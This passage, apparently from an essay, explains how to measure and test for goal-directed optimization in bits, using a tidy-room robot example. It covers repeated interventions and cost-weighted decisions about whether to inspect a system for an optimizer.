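Comparing systems under a single base measure is safer than interpreting one score alone, at least when the systems have the same goal. If the only outcomes are "tidy" and "untidy", an untidy room scores zero. A robot that tidies twice as often as another therefore averages twice as many bits, whatever the default probability of a tidy room.

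Intervening is better still, as in the test that Kenton and colleagues use to tell a mouse from a rock. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* also proposes interventions to distinguish the appearance of a goal from mechanisms that store and stabilise one. In the tidy room example, the experimenter could mess up the room again on three separate days. If the visitor has an independent 1 in 100 chance of coming each day, the default probability that the room ends up tidy all three times is one in a million. Three tidy rooms then give about 20 bits under the corrected default, enough for odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of a robot. The days should be far apart, because a visitor who stays for a week would make the three outcomes dependent.

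How much evidence to demand depends on how much damage each kind of mistake would do. If missing an optimizer would do 1,000 times as much damage as an unnecessary inspection, and an inspection would prevent that damage, there is more than enough reason to inspect even when the odds are 10 to 1 against an optimizer being present.
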